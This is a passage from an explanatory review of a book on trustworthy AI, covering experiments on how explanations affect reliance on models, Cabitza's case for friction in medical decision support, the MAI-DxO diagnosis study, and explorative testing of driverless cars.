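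For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, and participants either saw how it weighted those facts or saw only a black box. The apartments and predictions were the same however the model was presented, so the researchers could attribute differences in behavior to the presentation.

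Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But the researchers did not find that these participants followed its advice more closely when the advice was good. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

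The models' mistakes could be very large. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), the study's preprint, lists their errors for each apartment. The two-fact model priced one apartment at $1,190,000, which was 83% above its actual price of $649,000. The errors also give some support to using simple models. Over the twelve apartments with a known price, both models had an average error of about 21%, so the six extra facts hardly helped, although twelve apartments are too few to be sure.

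Differences in task and expertise may explain why this result seems to conflict with the pneumonia story, where seeing the rules exposed the mistake. The medical researchers knew the subject and were looking for faults in a model, while the participants in the experiment were members of the public estimating a price. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who check a system before anyone uses it, such as Strandburg's rulemakers, than to people who use it case by case, such as the adjudicators.

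But professionals can make mistakes too. Vaughan and Wallach, with Harmanpreet Kaur and others, studied data scientists, the people most likely to do the checking. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 of them, and surveyed another 197, as they used GAMs and SHAP to look for common problems in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them. They were enthusiastic about the tools' charts, but few could accurately describe what they showed.

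That study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the data scientists would have done better without the tools. A later controlled experiment with 119 practitioners, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), tested this by giving only some of them interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues explain this by "bounded rationality", the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, so a neat chart can make them stop looking too soon.

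Experience may help people judge a machine's decisions. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists. The novices used the tools out of curiosity, while the experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious. The earlier results justify this caution, though interviews cannot show that it led to better answers.

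### When the machine writes its own explanation

All these studies used models that predict a number or a category. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of its own answer, which readers may find more convincing than a chart. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) collects some of the evidence on whether such explanations help. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models likewise increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

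Explanations don't help people judge a system's answers if they raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100, and people accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 56 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. If explanations raise acceptance to 90% for both kinds, people accept 72 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so 20% of the accepted answers are still wrong. The extra correct answers might justify the extra errors in film recommendations, but not in deciding whether to send a patient home, where a mistake could be fatal.

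But the details of the explanation matter. Kim and colleagues found that people relied on answers more selectively when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the explanation. Chen and colleagues had found in 2023 that scoring the importance of each fact did not improve people's decisions, but giving explanations based on examples did. In both studies, the explanations that worked gave people a way to test the answer themselves.

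Lumbroso builds on this in a proposal for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The record of each important choice should include a condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. A second person should then be able to predict from the record what the agent will do when circumstances change. Such a record can be tested and found wrong, unlike a fluent justification. It also avoids Cox's problem, because nobody has to find out what a judge or a machine was really thinking. There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Lumbroso's three examples of handing work to AI come from his own practice, and he presents them as illustrations, not proof.

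Lumbroso's case for keeping such records also applies to people. In Virginia, judges who used a risk score in sentencing exercised their discretion along racial lines, even when offenders had identical scores. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and economists found the pattern only when they later studied the sentences in bulk. Publishing the score's formula would not have revealed the disparity, because it came from how the judges used the score.

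## Is an accurate, explainable system enough, and how was the book received?

A better risk score might not have made the Virginia judges' sentences fairer. Federico Cabitza, who studies medical decision support at the University of Milano-Bicocca, similarly argues in the book's sixth chapter, "Cobra AI", that doctors might still decide badly even if their diagnostic program were unbiased and all its advice explainable.

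### The cobra effect

The title comes from a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A "cobra effect" is a harm caused by the solution to a problem. According to Politi, Cabitza expects several such effects even from medical AI that has no technical faults.

One is overconfidence, since a doctor who reads a clear explanation may stop checking the advice. Cabitza and Natali (2022), in *Open, multiple, adjunct*, restate much of the chapter and call this the "white box paradox". They treat an explanation as another output that can be wrong, and that does more damage the more helpful it looks. The experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers support this view. Cabitza's group later found that a bad explanation can also make good advice less useful. In their study,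 22 students solving logic puzzles did worse when correct answers came with irrelevant explanations.

Another effect is loss of skill, which Cabitza calls "decision atrophy". Doctors who leave diagnosis to a program get less practice, so they become worse at noticing its mistakes and depend on it more. He also uses the phrase "digital dementia", though ordinary lack of practice would be enough for his argument. In an 18-month field study he co-wrote, junior radiologists feared that seeing the program's answers too early would stop them from learning. One radiologist said of findings that a mammography program had not flagged, "I can skip it without any problems". These reports describe fears and habits, but they don't measure whether skill declined.

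The last effect is deadlock. If a reliable program reports a fracture and an experienced radiologist sees none, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail. Asking for reasons may not settle the disagreement, because experts know many things they cannot put into words, and the reasons they give may be reconstructed afterward. Patients trust experts anyway, so Cabitza doubts that trust requires explanation. But a radiologist has a license, a record and colleagues who can object, so the comparison shows only that other safeguards can sometimes replace an explanation.

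### Friction and "AI-decentered humanity"

Cabitza's remedy is to make a program's advice harder to accept without thinking. He compares this to a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and to an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand so that its owner has to chase it. Cabitza and Natali describe several ways to build such friction into medical software:

- The doctor records a diagnosis first and only then sees the program's, as a second opinion.
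- The program offers several possible diagnoses, or the advice of two models that may disagree.
- The program gives no advice when its confidence is below a set level.

Comparing two models can help a doctor decide which X-rays to check again. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. A sensitive model flags 48 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. A stricter model flags only 35 of the X-rays with fractures and 19 of those without, all of which the sensitive model also flags. The models agree on 816 X-rays and disagree on 184, 13 of which show a fracture. The doctor would therefore have to check 184 X-rays again to find 13 fractures, and would still not be alerted to the two that both models miss.

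Cabitza calls his larger aim "AI-decentered humanity". He worries that "human-centered AI", by making tools as smooth as possible to use, weakens people's autonomy, intuition and accountability. He would keep AI as an "adjunct", something useful that the work does not depend on. A hospital that used AI this way could still read its X-rays if the software failed.

This goes further than keeping a "human in the loop". Cabitza and Natali object that the phrase often means a computer does nearly everything while a person stands by for emergencies, and that people in that position stop paying attention. But they concede that doctors may find friction annoying and refuse to use the system.

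They support their approach with "Kasparov's law", named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which holds that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong machine. This is no longer true in chess, because programs have become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. If the same happens in medicine, friction will need a justification other than accuracy.

### Doctors with AI, and doctors against it

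Cabitza's group has tested friction in two experiments, each with 16 orthopedic doctors who looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. In one, the doctors recorded a diagnosis and then saw three similar past cases, two that supported their answer and one that contradicted it. The program gave no verdict of its own. Doctors changed 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse, so errors fell from 61 to 55. That difference could be due to chance. None of the six trainees became more accurate, although they rated the help more highly than the specialists did.

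In the other experiment, doctors saw the program's diagnosis first, then two similar cases, one it had diagnosed correctly and one it had got wrong. This was meant to make them consider how much to trust the program this time. They changed about 4% of their answers, more often for the worse, though this too could be due to chance. The more experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes, yet they found the help more useful than the less experienced doctors did.

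Neither experiment shows that friction improves diagnosis, and both were too short to test Cabitza's main concern, which is what happens to doctors' skills over years. The evidence on whether doctors would accept friction is more encouraging. Eleven Swiss radiologists tried one mock-up that gave a single diagnosis and another that gave three or four with evidence for each. They tended to prefer the second and did not find it noticeably harder to use, but they worked with still images and without clinical time pressure.

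A much better-known study tested doctors and AI separately. Microsoft published this study of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and the doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

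In *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) explains that a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the reasoning for contradictions. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Without the panel, GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. The panel linked the bleeding gums to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

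The panel has the friction Cabitza recommends, with several hypotheses and a built-in dissenter, but only inside the software. This may well improve the advice, though a doctor who sees only the final diagnosis gets no practice from it.

Even as a comparison of AI with doctors, the study has limits. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the doctors worked alone and that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better. A hospital study is to follow.

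The comparison's main gap for Cabitza's argument is that it does not cover doctors who use the system. Suppose that in 100 hard cases the system is right in 83, the doctor in 36, and both in 30 (the 30 is invented). Only the system is right in 53 cases, only the doctor in 6, and neither in 11. A doctor who always followed the system would get 83 right. Compared with that, one who could always tell which was correct would get 6 more, or 89, and one who never changed a first diagnosis would get 47 fewer, or 36.

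So if friction makes doctors doubt good advice, it does more harm as systems improve. Cabitza's argument is most convincing when the doctor and the program are about equally good. Otherwise, it depends on what else doctors contribute, such as information the program lacks. In the field study, radiologists knew the patient's history, so they were able to correct a program that had flagged scar tissue as disease.

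Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier *Science* study, which found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends treating such models as "adjuncts" until further trials validate them. Cabitza uses the same word, but his worries about skill and responsibility would remain even if the trials went well.

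### Explanation looks back, prediction looks forward

Unlike a program that advises a doctor, a driverless car may act before anyone can overrule it. Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2021), in *The Importance of Prediction in Designing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, accept that people need to know the reasons for automated decisions. But as Politi reports their argument, an explanation comes after the event, and people who are deciding whether to trust a machine need to know beforehand that it will not hurt them. For example, if a car hits someone because low sun blinded its camera, an explanation will help the investigators, but it would have been more useful to know in advance how the car behaves in low sun.

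Philosophers once treated prediction and explanation as the same task. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described explanation as deducing an event from general laws and the conditions at the time. The same deduction is a prediction if made before an eclipse and an explanation if made afterwards. Critics replied that many fields have only statistical regularities, and developed other accounts of explanation. Prediction dropped out of the discussion, and Politi sees the same neglect of prediction in debates about AI.

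The difficulty with prediction is external validity, or whether test results hold outside the test. Suppose a car crosses 3,000 junctions in dry daylight without an error. Its engineers can then be 95% confident that its error rate at such junctions is below about 1 in 1,000. But suppose a tenth of the junctions it meets in service are wet and dark, and it fails at 1 in 20 of those. Its overall error rate will then be at least 1 in 200, which more tests in dry daylight would not reveal.

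Amigoni and Schiaffonati therefore recommend "explorative experiments", in which engineers put the machine in a realistic setting and vary the conditions to learn how it behaves, rather than test a hypothesis under controlled conditions as in an ordinary scientific experiment. For a car, they would change the light and the weather, and include pedestrians who ignore the rules. Amigoni and Schiaffonati hope to generalize from each case to similar ones by choosing the settings carefully.

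Politi thinks they take this last step too quickly. Somebody has to judge which cases are similar, and that judgment can be wrong. An AI system may also learn from the test and change its behavior, whereas a bridge keeps much the same properties while engineers test it. It would then be hard to interpret the results, or even to say when the experiment had ended.

A developer can partly solve the second problem by stopping a model from learning before the tests begin, releasing that version, and testing every update as if it were a new machine. This would be slow and expensive, but it would give an experiment a clear end. People would still change their behavior, though. Pedestrians who discover that driverless cars always brake may start stepping out in front of them, and then the old results will no longer apply.

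Politi's worry about similarity is harder to answer. The two experiments on orthopedic doctors used the same task and nearly the same kind of help, yet their results leaned in opposite directions. Neither result was statistically conclusive, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from one clinic, or one city's roads, to another.

### Ethics with the help of AI

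Cabitza, Amigoni and Schiaffonati all look for ways to protect people from AI's mistakes and side effects. In the book's final chapter, *The AI of ethics*, the computer scientist Robert Williamson (2021) argues that people "have largely had it backwards" when they ask how to control AI's ethical effects. He sees AI as an extension of human reasoning rather than a rival to it, which changes its implications for people's autonomy. He traces the harm to how people use AI and argues that solving many ethical problems depends on using such technologies better.

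The fairness dispute about the COMPAS risk score may be a good example of what he has in mind, though this is an interpretation. Human judges had always balanced different kinds of mistake against each other, but people made the conflict between notions of fairness precise only when they argued about a piece of software. Other writers propose more direct help from AI. In 2018, for example, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu suggested that it could improve people's moral reasoning.

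Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, hold a similar view of AI. They draw on the "extended mind" thesis that a tool can become as essential to someone's thinking as the brain is. Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, set out the contrary thought that a calculator gives people the right answer without improving their own mathematical ability, because it does the arithmetic for them. This is close to Cabitza's worry about doctors. Someone who always asks a program whether to keep a promise may act well without getting better at moral judgment.

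Williamson's claim about use faces a bigger problem, because designers settle some uses in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that technical systems in a social setting always make some human decisions more likely than others. Cristianini's recommender, for example, maximizes clicks. Viewers who waste an evening on it are using it as its makers intended, and they cannot set it to maximize something else.

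Williamson could reply that design is also a human choice, so the company is misusing AI when it builds such a product. That is a fair point about blame, but it stretches "use" to cover everything people do with a technology, including inventing it. The claim that harm comes from use is then true of every technology and no longer helps a regulator decide whether to inspect the product or its users. The narrower claim that the same statistical methods can serve good and bad products still holds, and is worth remembering when people propose to ban a method.

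### Reception

The book attracted little public discussion. Politi appears to have written the only published review. He praises the editors for bringing together experts from several disciplines and five countries, and finds "invaluable food for thought" in every chapter, though not for beginners. He also credits Amigoni and Schiaffonati with showing that questions about the ethics of AI are also questions about how to run experiments.

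Citations of the chapters are hard to count because indexes cover book chapters poorly. The repository record for Amigoni and Schiaffonati's chapter shows one citation in Web of Science, a large index of academic work. The chapter by Rieder, Simon and Wong received more attention, including a long discussion by Freiman. Much of the book's later influence has come through its authors' own work, such as Cristianini's 2023 book and Cabitza's research on friction. In *Beyond cyborgs*, for instance, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) replace the question of where the intelligence of AI is with "Where does AI intelligently operate?"

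Politi's main criticism is that AI becomes a different thing in each application, and that rules for trustworthy AI "in general" risk being too vague to apply. Comparing adjacent chapters, he argues that Cabitza's friction would not suit a driverless car, which has to avoid harm on its own and would no longer be autonomous if a person had to choose among its outputs. Explorative experiments seem to him a poor fit for software that advises doctors. He would start from particular cases and work up to tentative general norms.

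He is right that the remedies don't fully transfer, but parts of them do. A car cannot ask its passenger to pick one of three ways to avoid a cyclist, but it can slow down or pull over when its confidence is low, which resembles Cabitza and Natali's program that withholds advice. Explorative experiments on medical software also seem possible if researchers test the doctor and the program together. They could vary the cases, the workload and the order in which advice appears, and see how the decisions change. The experiments on orthopedic doctors already did some of this on a small scale.

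Another possible reply to Politi is that a general standard does not require a general method. Engineers test bridges and drug companies test medicines in different ways, yet "safe" means something in both fields. Similarly, a hospital and a car maker can both ask who might be harmed, how the system behaves outside its tests, and who is responsible for its failures. Politi's criticism applies more to guidelines that only ask such questions than to the questions themselves.

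Since his review, AI has also become less fragmented than he supposed. Сизов reports that Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies, that it performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models. Developers build many other products on the same general-purpose models, so a fault in one model can appear in medicine, law and customer service at once. Inspecting each application separately might miss the common cause. But the model's maker cannot know how every hospital will use it, so Politi's case-by-case work is still necessary.
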